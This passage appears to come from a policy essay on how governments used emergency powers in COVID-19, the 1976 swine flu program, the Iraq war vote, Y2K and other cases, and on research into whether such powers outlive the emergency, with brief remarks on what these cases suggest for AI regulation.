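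The FDA withdrew the authorization on June 15. In a memo, FDA (2020) reviewers wrote that the authorized doses were unlikely to affect the virus and that the early calculations suggesting otherwise had compared the wrong drug concentrations. A large randomized trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and doctors were reporting serious heart problems in patients. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* notes that critics had accused the agency of giving in to Trump, and that the agency took more than six weeks to act after first raising safety concerns.

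The FDA could say in its defense that the authorization was narrow and that many doctors were already prescribing the drugs. But a large randomized trial was a better way to learn quickly whether they worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began enrolling patients in March 2020, answered that question in under three months. It found in the same month as that answer that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

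### How many lives did speed save?

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modeled 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths by December 2021, based on official death counts. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when based on excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same without vaccines. This probably makes both estimates too high, since many people would have stayed at home longer.

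*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower estimate of 2.5 million lives saved from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is about one life saved for every 5,400 doses, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

Deaths prevented before full approval are a better guide to what speed achieved than either of these figures, because the vaccines would have arrived eventually. Alison Galvani and colleagues estimated in *Deaths and Hospitalizations Averted by Rapid U.S. Vaccination Rollout* (2021) that vaccination had prevented about 279,000 American deaths by the end of June 2021, when every dose was still under emergency authorization. Even if the true number is only an eighth of that, the ratio of the central global estimate to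 the highest, about 35,000 more Americans would have died if vaccination had waited for full approval. This is very good evidence that waiting can do more harm than rushing.

### Evictions and the border

Two other American measures stretched the Public Health Service Act of 1944. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from homes with federal backing for 120 days. After that ban ran out, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued its own in September. It covered tenants nationwide who could not pay their rent and met an income limit, which was $99,000 for most single people. The CDC relied on a section of the Act that lets it make rules necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The section's examples include fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals.

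The CDC had a real health argument for its eviction ban, because evicted families often move in with relatives or into shelters. Kathryn Leifheit and colleagues, in *Expiring Eviction Moratoriums and COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality* (2021), compared states that let their own bans lapse in 2020 with states that kept them. They linked the lapses to about 10,700 extra deaths by early September. States that ended their bans early may have been less cautious in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller.

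Congress extended the CDC's eviction ban once, for a month, and the agency then renewed it without Congress. In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the ban in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast a deciding vote, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority and would need a new law to continue the ban past July. Congress passed none, and on August 3 the CDC issued a slightly narrower ban. President Biden conceded that most of the legal scholars he had consulted expected it to fail, but said the lawsuits would allow time to pay out rental aid. On August 26 the Court voted six to three to end the ban. The majority asked whether the same power would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick.

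By then the eviction ban had run for nearly a year, so the government had gotten most of the benefit of a power it probably never had. Passing a law sooner would not have solved the underlying problem either, because by the end of July states and cities had paid out only about $5 billion of the more than $46 billion in rental aid that Congress had provided.

The border policy lasted much longer and had a weaker health basis. On March 20, 2020, the CDC used a neighboring section of the 1944 Act to block people without valid papers from entering at the land borders. Border agents expelled them, often within hours and without hearing asylum claims. The policy, which became known as Title 42 after the part of the US Code that contains the law, ended on May 11, 2023. By then, agents had used it about 2.8 million times, often against the same people more than once.

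Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's quarantine division, refused to sign the Title 42 order to turn migrants away at the border. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-in-command, later told a House committee that the evidence at the time did not support it. The virus was already spreading widely inside the country, and before COVID-19 appeared, Trump's aides had looked for a disease that would justify closing the border. Defenders of the order answered that border stations were crowded and that holding people there for days would infect migrants and agents. That worry was reasonable in March 2020, but much less so once tests and vaccines were plentiful. In March 2022 a federal appeals court wrote that it was far from clear that the order still served any health purpose.

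Biden kept the policy too. The CDC tried to end it in May 2022, but a judge in Louisiana stopped the agency because it had not asked for public comment first. The CDC had not waited for comment before starting the expulsions either. That December the Supreme Court kept the rule in force at the request of states that feared a rise in migration. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, writing that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". By then, almost nobody defended Title 42 as a health measure, which makes it one of the clearest cases of repurposing in any of these emergencies.

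### Paying first and checking later

In March 2020 Congress also passed the CARES Act, which provided over $2 trillion in relief. To get the money out fast, the act removed many checks on applicants. Self-employed people could claim unemployment benefits by certifying their own earnings. The Small Business Administration, which ran the main business programs, could not require tax records from disaster loan applicants.

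The Small Business Administration's inspector general estimated in 2023 that more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans and grants, at least 17% of the total, went to potentially fraudulent applicants. The agency put the likely fraud at $36 billion. The two disagree partly over how many suspicious signs count as fraud. Congress's auditors estimated that fraud took another $100–135 billion from the unemployment programs, or 11–15% of what they paid.

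Still, the money arrived when people needed it. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, yet the Census Bureau's broader measure of poverty, which counts government aid, fell that year. The bureau calculated that unemployment benefits alone kept 5.5 million people out of poverty.

The case is weaker for the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses about $800 billion in loans that they mostly never had to repay. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimated that only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went largely to owners, investors and creditors, most of it legally. The inspector general estimated fraud in the program at $64 billion, about 8% of the total, so poor targeting cost far more than fraud did. The paper explains that other rich countries targeted their aid better because they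 already had the payroll systems to do it.

Some checks would have taken little time because the government already held the records needed to expose questionable Social Security numbers. In January 2023 a federal oversight committee reported that applicants had used 69,323 such numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in business aid.

### Britain's rushed Act and its priority lane

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020. The Commons took it through all its stages on March 23 without a vote, and it became law on March 25. The bill ran to more than 300 pages and gave the government power to detain and isolate people, ban gatherings and shut ports and airports.

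Britain's main emergency powers were set to expire after two years, and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Two years was the longest limit that Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020) found among nearly 60 democracies. Most of those countries set limits of between 15 days and three months. Even so, the British sunset clause worked. Ministers dropped some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022.

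Ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health law, not through the Act. The 1984 law let them act first and get approval later. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on Monday, March 23, and the regulations took effect on Thursday, a day after Parliament had left for Easter. The Commons first voted on them on May 4, almost six weeks after they had made it a crime to leave home without a reasonable excuse. Parliament sat from Monday to Wednesday in the week of the announcement, so it could have voted before the regulations took effect without delaying them.

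Ministers issued hundreds more regulations during the pandemic, some published only hours before they took effect. In September 2020 the Speaker of the Commons accused the government of treating the House with contempt, and ministers promised to hold votes on major national measures before they took effect where possible. In December the Court of Appeal ruled that the 1984 law authorized the lockdown, so the problem was weak oversight rather than illegality.

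The police misused the Coronavirus Act from the first week. On March 28, 2020, officers arrested Marie Dinou at Newcastle railway station after she would not explain why she was traveling, and magistrates fined her £660. The power they used applied only to people who might be infectious, and nobody had suggested that she was. Prosecutors had her conviction set aside and then reviewed every other charge under the Act. All of the roughly 250 charges in the first year were wrong. Confusion is a more likely explanation than malice, because officers had only had days to read the two new sets of rules they were enforcing.

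Haste did more lasting damage in buying protective equipment. In spring 2020 hospitals were running short of masks and gowns, and buyers worldwide were bidding against each other. Officials bought without competitive tenders, as the law allowed in an emergency, and set up a priority lane for offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. It found no evidence that ministers had chosen the suppliers.

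In January 2022 the High Court ruled the priority lane unlawful because it treated bidders unequally. The judge also found that the two firms at issue would very probably have won their contracts anyway. Officials had thousands of offers and had to decide which to read first, but they could have sorted them by a firm's experience or stock instead of its contacts.

The health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it had spent on protective equipment in the year to March 2021. More than half of the loss came from a fall in market prices, which any buyer would have suffered. Some of the rest came from equipment that hospitals could not use. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million because the firm could not show that its surgical gowns were sterile. The Conservative peer Michelle Mone had recommended PPE Medpro to ministers.

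### Hungary's six years of decrees

The March 2020 act that let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree in Hungary had no end date. It also criminalized spreading false or distorted facts that hindered the official response. A minister promised that the emergency would end sooner than in most of Europe. It ended that June, but the government declared another in November. That one lasted until June 1, 2022, according to Daily News Hungary. A week before it expired, the government declared a new emergency, citing the war in Ukraine. Parliament, where Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, extended it for about six months at a time, according to Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025).

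*Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) counted more than 1,000 emergency decrees since March 2020, which overrode more than 200 existing laws and rules for varying periods. More than a hundred of the decrees had no visible connection to either the pandemic or the war. One barred banks from removing cash machines, and another gave the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation.

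On February 3, 2026, two months before an election, Hungary's government issued a decree ending the court cases in which Budapest and other local governments were contesting a payment to the state. The decree also barred them from suing again, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) says the government was targeting cities run by the opposition. The government abused its power by using the war in neighboring Ukraine to cancel lawsuits against itself.

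*From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management*, a legal study, argues that neither Hungary's constitutional court nor its parliament meaningfully controlled the government. In 2025 the court dealt with 24 challenges to emergency decrees without ruling on the substance of any. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other fifteen because the government had already repealed the challenged decrees.

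The emergency, which the court had not ended, lapsed in mid-May 2026 after voters removed Orbán in the April 12 election. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the incoming prime minister, Péter Magyar, had asked for it to continue until May 31, because at least 150 decrees would otherwise lapse overnight. The outgoing government refused. On May 9, at its first sitting, the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law, including caps on fuel prices and shop markups. Some of these measures, such as a pause on loan payments for farmers, have end dates, but others do not. They survived because so much of the economy had come to depend on them that dropping them all at once would have caused chaos.

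Hungary still has a separate state of emergency over migration, which has been in force since 2016. In September 2026, Magyar's government extended it to December 31. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that might justify it no longer exist.

Hungary's democratic decline began under Orbán in 2010, so emergency powers did not start it. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of Hungary, India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela concludes that such powers sped up democratic decline in those countries. The researchers chose only countries where democracy was already eroding, so the study can't show how often emergency rule has this effect elsewhere. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

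### Singapore's contact-tracing data

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which users had been near one another. Ministers promised that officials would use the data only to trace contacts. Nearly 80% of residents had joined by January 2021, when a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already obtained data from it in a murder case.

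The police needed no new emergency power because Singapore's ordinary criminal procedure law lets them demand almost any data. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister behind the promise, admitted that he had not thought of that law. In February 2021, after an outcry, Parliament limited police use of the system's data to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

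People had handed over the data because of a promise, and a health program that depends on trust has to keep such promises, even if using the data to catch a murderer can be defended. Australia had dealt with the problem at the start by passing a law in May 2020 that made it a crime to use its app's data for almost anything except contact tracing.

### What comparisons across countries found

*Pandemic backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, found no sign that countries with more violations of democratic rules had lower death rates. It used data from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that measures democracy, which tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. The violations included discriminatory restrictions, violent enforcement, emergency measures without time limits, and curbs on legislatures or the press.

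This is a correlation, and governments facing worse outbreaks may have been more tempted to break the rules. But governments that silence the press may also undercount deaths, which would make their results look better than they were. The study is evidence against the claim that a government must escape scrutiny to fight a virus well. It does not show that lockdowns failed, because it did not treat proportionate, time-limited restrictions as violations.

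Courts and legislatures were also more active than many scholars expected. Posner and Vermeule had long argued that both mostly defer to the executive in a crisis. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested this claim on pandemic responses around the world in *The Bound Executive* (2021) and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often limited what national leaders could do. In April 2020, for example, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service could not keep tracking patients' phones without legislation authorizing it, and a court in Malawi blocked a lockdown that made no provision for the poor. Several American state courts struck down governors' orders, and many state legislatures later cut governors' emergency powers.

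A count of interventions can overstate how much they mattered, because some came too late to change anything. Spain's government had to ask parliament to renew its first state of emergency every 15 days. In October 2020 parliament agreed to a new one lasting six months, which left members little control over it. The Constitutional Court ruled the six-month term unconstitutional a year later, but the state of emergency had ended more than five months earlier.

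## What happened when governments rushed to meet a forecast danger?

Governments took most of the shortcuts described so far after hijackers had struck, banks had begun to fail or the coronavirus had begun to spread. AI already does some harm, but the worst harms that people want emergency powers to prevent, such as an engineered plague or humans losing control of AI, are still forecasts. Closer precedents are cases in which officials acted against a danger that had not arrived and might never arrive. The US government did this when it prepared for a flu pandemic in 1976 and for computer failures in the late 1990s, and when it acted against the threat of Iraqi weapons in 2002.

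### Swine flu: one decision instead of several

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the CDC's laboratory identified the virus in him and three others as swine flu. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to the virus.

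*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the next health secretary, used files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Thirteen soldiers had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. But by early March investigators had found no other human outbreak anywhere in the world.

The CDC's outside advisers met on March 10. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. Few expected it to be as severe as the 1918 pandemic. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that it would be that severe was also 2%, the chance of another pandemic like 1918's was 1 in 2,500.

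Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. David Sencer, the CDC's director, had already discussed storage with his staff and rejected it, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and they thought air travel would spread the flu faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

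Vaccine production imposed one real deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. In a memo of March 13, Sencer called the situation "go or no go". He listed four options, but Neustadt and Fineberg judge that he framed three of them to be rejected. The fourth was to make the vaccine and give it to the whole country, although only the manufacturing had to start at once.

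Officials also described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up the government. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". White House aides believed the memo would leak if President Gerald Ford said no. On March 24 Ford met a group of scientists that did not include Alexander, asked for objections and heard none. That afternoon he announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", and within 22 days he had signed a law providing the $135 million he wanted.

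### The second law and the halt

In June the vaccine makers' insurers refused to cover them against lawsuits, and the makers would not bottle the vaccine without cover. Congress had little sympathy until early August, when a mysterious lung disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Congressional and health department staff drafted a bill over a weekend that made the federal government the defendant in any claim. The CDC ruled out swine flu as the cause on August 5, but the Senate passed the bill on August 10, the House approved it without giving members copies, and Ford signed it on August 12.

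By then nobody had found a new case for six months. In July Ford had asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week. But, as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, an "unknown" probability cannot fall, and officials had never put a number on the risk that they could lower as the news improved.

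Vaccination began on October 1. More than 40 million people got the shot in eleven weeks, twice the previous record for a flu season. In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the program on December 16. By then, only one more person, in Missouri, had caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

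Early figures suggested that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to roughly 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues reported in 1979 that 532 recently vaccinated people had developed it, though some would have fallen ill anyway. The review article *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the rate at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 extra cases in total.

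### Was the swine flu program a mistake?

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's own memo, which gave the 1918 death toll in its second point.

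A comparison of expected deaths gives the program some support. If the vaccine killed 1 in 2 million recipients, vaccinating 200 million people would have caused about 100 deaths. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 70,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of a similar one meant 1,400 expected deaths. But officials did not know the vaccine's risk in March, and by October the chance of a pandemic was probably well below 2%.

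Neustadt and Fineberg mainly fault officials for not deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Alexander had suggested a workable rule in a letter to Sencer that spring, which was to make the vaccine but hold it back if no further outbreak had appeared by September. In 1977, Congress's auditors recommended that the department set points for formal review when it had to decide on very limited data. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss this proposal in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later taught officials to ask "Alexander's question", which is what new facts would make them change their minds.

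Storing the vaccine was also risky, because the CDC estimated that most vaccination drives would take two to three months, and a pandemic could have spread everywhere by then. Neustadt and Fineberg found the CDC's staff study weak, because the staff assumed that clinics would close on Sundays and did not consider training a reserve of vaccinators beforehand. One state health commissioner said his staff could have reached everyone in six weeks. Nobody tested either estimate. Britain bought only a small stockpile and offered shots to people at high risk. It lost nothing as a result, but it could not have known that in the spring.

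### Iraq: a vote before the evidence was in

In September 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress to authorize war with Iraq. He argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding a nuclear program and might arm terrorists. The intelligence agencies had no up-to-date assessment of these claims. After senators demanded one, the agencies wrote it in about three weeks and delivered it to Congress at the start of October. In the classified version, State Department analysts disputed the nuclear claim, and Energy Department experts doubted that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The public version did not explain these disagreements. The House approved the war authorization 296–133 on October 10, and the Senate approved it 77–23 early the next morning.

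The invasion did not begin until March 2003. In the meantime, UN inspectors returned to Iraq, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no active weapons programs. Congress had no further vote in which to consider these findings. Senator Carl Levin's amendment would have authorized force only with UN approval and had Congress consider separately whether to go to war without it, but it failed 24–75. Senator Robert Byrd's proposal to set an end date for the authorization failed 31–66.

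Supporters of the early vote argued that only a credible threat would make Iraq admit inspectors, whom it had kept out since 1998. They may well have been right, although Levin's version would also have threatened force. More time might not have changed the result, since many foreign intelligence services also believed Iraq had banned weapons. But a longer debate would have given members time to read the assessment. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

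American investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The authorization outlived both Saddam Hussein and the war, which President Obama declared over in 2011. Presidents also repurposed it. Trump cited it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, and according to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2025), both the Trump and Biden administrations used it for strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. The House first voted for repeal in 2019, but the two chambers did not both include it in the same year's defense bill until 2025, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). Trump signed the repeal on December 18, 2025, more than 23 years after Congress voted for the authorization.

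### What the Iraq war may suggest about AI

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that 9/11 led to the invasion of Iraq by changing who had influence. Some Republicans had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since the 1990s but were only one faction among several in Bush's government. Although Iraq had no part in the attacks, they seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile states were dangerous. Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster could shift influence in the same way. If someone used AI to kill thousands of people, for example, people whose main fear is AI taking over might gain influence, and they might choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

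Shlegeris says he is no expert on the war, and one case is not enough to tell how often this happens. He also notes that COVID-19 did not make governments similarly afraid of worse biological threats. One reader objected that he had left out oil. But something similar happened in the swine flu program without any great shock. Neustadt and Fineberg traced the program to seven or eight personal agendas that happened to converge. For example, several advisers had long wanted to show the public the value of preventive medicine. This is a reason to check whether a long-held plan fits the event that made it popular, though the people who hold it may still be right about the danger.

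### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared this would cause failures in power grids, banks and air traffic control. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs, including $8.5 billion in federal money, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

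The US government took few shortcuts in preparing for the Y2K computer bug, even though the deadline was fixed. The Senate's Y2K committee thought there was too little time to regulate most industries. Instead, a presidential council set up more than 20 working groups of agencies and trade associations. Congress passed one law to protect firms that shared information in good faith and another to discourage frivolous lawsuits, and the Senate committee alone held 35 hearings. This worked partly because companies wanted to save their own computers. An AI developer has less reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

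Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some Medicare payments were delayed, some emergency phone lines had trouble and a spy satellite system had a fault. Some people concluded that they had fallen for what News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* calls "a big-money bamboozle".

Critics of the Y2K spending found their best evidence abroad. Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and the low level of disruption in other countries surprised even the Senate committee. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the money was unproductive or misdirected. Defenders answer, as Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* explains, that American systems were larger and more complex, and that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person. Countries that started late could also copy repairs others had already worked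 out.

Stephen Horn, who led the House's oversight of the repairs, offered another defense, according to Computerworld. He argued that private companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have allowed waste. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because companies took advice from the same experts and feared the same lawsuits.

The Y2K alarm over chips built into machinery was largely false, but the software faults were real. Forecasters had expected 2–3% of the chips to fail, while tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Staff did not notice until May 2000.

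### What an absent disaster can prove

When people work hard to prevent a danger and nothing happens, they learn little about whether the danger was real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, that a real one would certainly strike if nobody acted, and that a program would stop it nine times in ten. If the program goes ahead and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only to about 47%. If nobody had acted and nothing had happened, the official could conclude that the danger wasn't real.

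The 1976 swine flu vaccination program prevented almost nothing. The virus had all but vanished months before the first shots, and it did not break out in countries that vaccinated few people. But the absence of an epidemic doesn't prove that the advisers' estimates were wrong, because a danger with a 10% chance should fail to appear nine times in ten. Judging their skill would require a long record of numerical forecasts, and in 1976 they did not even tell one another their numbers.

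The claim about Iraq was easier to test because inspectors could look for weapons that supposedly already existed. Engineers working on the year-2000 problem could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed. Some claims about AI can also be tested, such as whether a frontier model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Others, such as whether a future model will escape human control, are more like the flu forecast. If a government restricts AI and no disaster follows, both supporters and critics of the restriction will say they were right. Officials could make that dispute easier to settle by publishing, before they act, how likely they think the danger is and which test results would lead them to lift the restriction.

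## How often do emergency powers outlive the emergency, and what ends them?

Officials may keep an emergency power even after seeing the evidence they had said would make them give it up. Britain kept its wartime identity cards for more than six years after the war, but let its 2008 power to take over banks expire on schedule. Scholars have tested a general theory of why powers last and compared hundreds of emergencies around the world, but nobody has reliably calculated how often emergency powers outlive the emergency. This is partly because a declaration, the laws passed under it and the agencies that enforce them can end at different times.

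### Higgs's ratchet

Robert Higgs, the economist who doubted the wartime output statistics, gave the ratchet effect its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government since the late nineteenth century. He divided a crisis into five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity (when the new controls are at full strength), retrenchment, and a new normal. He argued that government shrinks during retrenchment but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis, so a fall in spending after a war doesn't refute him.

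In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) blames the incomplete retreat on opportunists inside and outside government, who use each phase to get what they want. When the crisis ends, some of the new agencies, laws and court precedents remain, and the public has changed its mind about what government should do.

In the United States, agencies and laws created for one emergency have shaped the response to later ones. The War Finance Corporation, which lent to industry in the First World War, became the model for a much larger lending agency in 1932, and Eugene Meyer ran both. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to close every bank in the country for a week. People who benefit from emergency measures also defend them. New York tenants got rent control in 1943 under wartime price rules, the state took it over after the war, and a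 dwindling number of apartments still have it.

Justice Robert Jackson, who dissented in the Korematsu case, worried about the precedent it set. A military order would end with the war, he wrote, but a ruling that approved it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claims an urgent need. The Supreme Court did not disown the ruling until 2018, 74 years later. No president interned another ethnic group in that time, so this precedent did less harm than Jackson feared.

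Changes in people's beliefs matter most in Higgs's account and are the hardest part to check. People can also come to dislike the powers they lived under during a crisis, as British drivers did with identity cards.

### Does government spending show a ratchet?

Spending is easier to measure than power, so economists have mostly tested the theory on budgets. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued in 1961 that British spending rose in steps, because people who had put up with high taxes in wartime tolerated them afterwards. In *War Making and State Making* (1985), Karen Rasler and William Thompson used long runs of spending and tax data for Britain, France, Japan and the United States to show that the largest wars left permanent increases and smaller wars usually didn't. Randall Holcombe, in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993), disputed that ratchets explain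 much of the growth in US federal spending.

US federal spending figures show why people disagree about the ratchet. Spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948, which suggests hardly any ratchet. By 1953 it was back to about 20%, and it has rarely been much lower since. Believers in the ratchet will say the war had made such spending acceptable, while skeptics will point to the Korean War, the Soviet Union and the growth of old-age pensions. After COVID-19, federal spending fell from about 31% of the economy in 2020 to between 22% and 23% in 2023, compared with 21% in 2019. Part of the remaining difference was interest on the debt.

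Spending is also a poor measure of a government's power over people, as Higgs himself believed. The power to detain someone without trial, for example, costs almost nothing.

Posner and Vermeule attacked the theory more broadly in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They asked why a change made in a crisis should be harder to reverse than any other, since the people who lose from it can organize too. They also observed that Americans' civil liberties grew over the twentieth century despite two world wars and the Cold War, which is the opposite of what a one-way ratchet would produce. Where a power did last, officials may have learned during the emergency that it was also useful in normal times.

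They are right that powers often recede. Rationing, price control and the bank rescue fund all ended, which refutes the claim that emergency powers never do. But the general growth of liberty doesn't show that any particular power ended, or that liberty wouldn't have grown faster without it. Their point about usefulness also needs evidence in each case. It is plausible for income tax withholding but not for the bulk collection of phone records, which produced little.

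The World Health Organization's emergency powers have both grown and shrunk. *To tier or not to tier* recounts that member states wrote the organization's exceptional powers into the international health rules after the 2003 SARS outbreak. A strong backlash followed the 2009 H1N1 flu, and reforms separated countries' own measures from the organization's global alert phases. After COVID-19, the rules gained a formal category of "pandemic emergency".

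### Comparing hundreds of emergencies

About 90% of constitutions provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on how often countries recover. It measures how long countries took after 850 emergencies to regain their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. A fair share recovered very quickly, others took very long, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. These measures rate whole countries, so a country could regain its old rating and still keep an emergency surveillance law.

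In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) checked whether governments obeyed their own constitutions in 853 declared emergencies, and classed 115 (about 13%) as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules when declaring it or during it, or let it run past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

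The 13% figure can miss abuse, because a government whose parliament keeps approving extensions, as Hungary's did, may break no constitutional rule. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found more unlawful declarations where the constitution required a second chamber to approve the declaration, perhaps because governments then had one more rule to break.

The pandemic reversed one of these results. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely where the rule of law was stronger. This is probably because autocrats had little need to break rules that barely restrained them, while democratic governments in a hurry exceeded strict, well-known limits.

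### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

The most quoted figure in this field comes from Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), reported that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. The study used V-Dem Institute ratings, which rely on more than 3,000 country experts, to identify 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown, and matched these with two lists of declared emergencies.

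The 75% increase is relative. If a democracy had a 4% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, the chance would rise to 7% in an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without serious decline. But 86% of the declines that did coincide with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy, according to Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019).

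Their calculation accounts for other influences on democracy, including economic development and inequality, but it can't fully account for a leader's intentions. A president who plans to jail opponents has a good reason to declare an emergency first, and democracy might have declined without the declaration. Turkey's government was already tightening its control of courts and the press before the failed coup of 2016 gave it grounds for emergency rule. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem in their title, which refers to a fever, a symptom of illness. They argue that an emergency can also worsen democratic decline. The mass dismissals in Turkey make that easy to believe, but the 75% figure doesn't measure the size of that effect. The measurements also overlap somewhat, because an emergency that restricts assembly or the press may by itself lower a country's democracy rating.

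One way around the problem is to study emergencies that no leader could have planned. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, did this for consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared after man-made events at home, but not with those declared after natural disasters. This suggests that the legal declaration alone does little damage. Leaders' intentions may not explain the difference, though, because a flood emergency is often local and rarely gives anyone a reason to arrest journalists. Stewart (2024), in *EmPower Data*, lists declarations from 1995 to 2022 and, when possible, records where each was directed, which should allow a closer comparison.

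Most of the damage in declining democracies may also come from something other than emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* compares three ways terrorism could weaken a democracy, and tentatively puts more weight on the growth of a repressive state and on corrosive, populist politics than on emergency powers.

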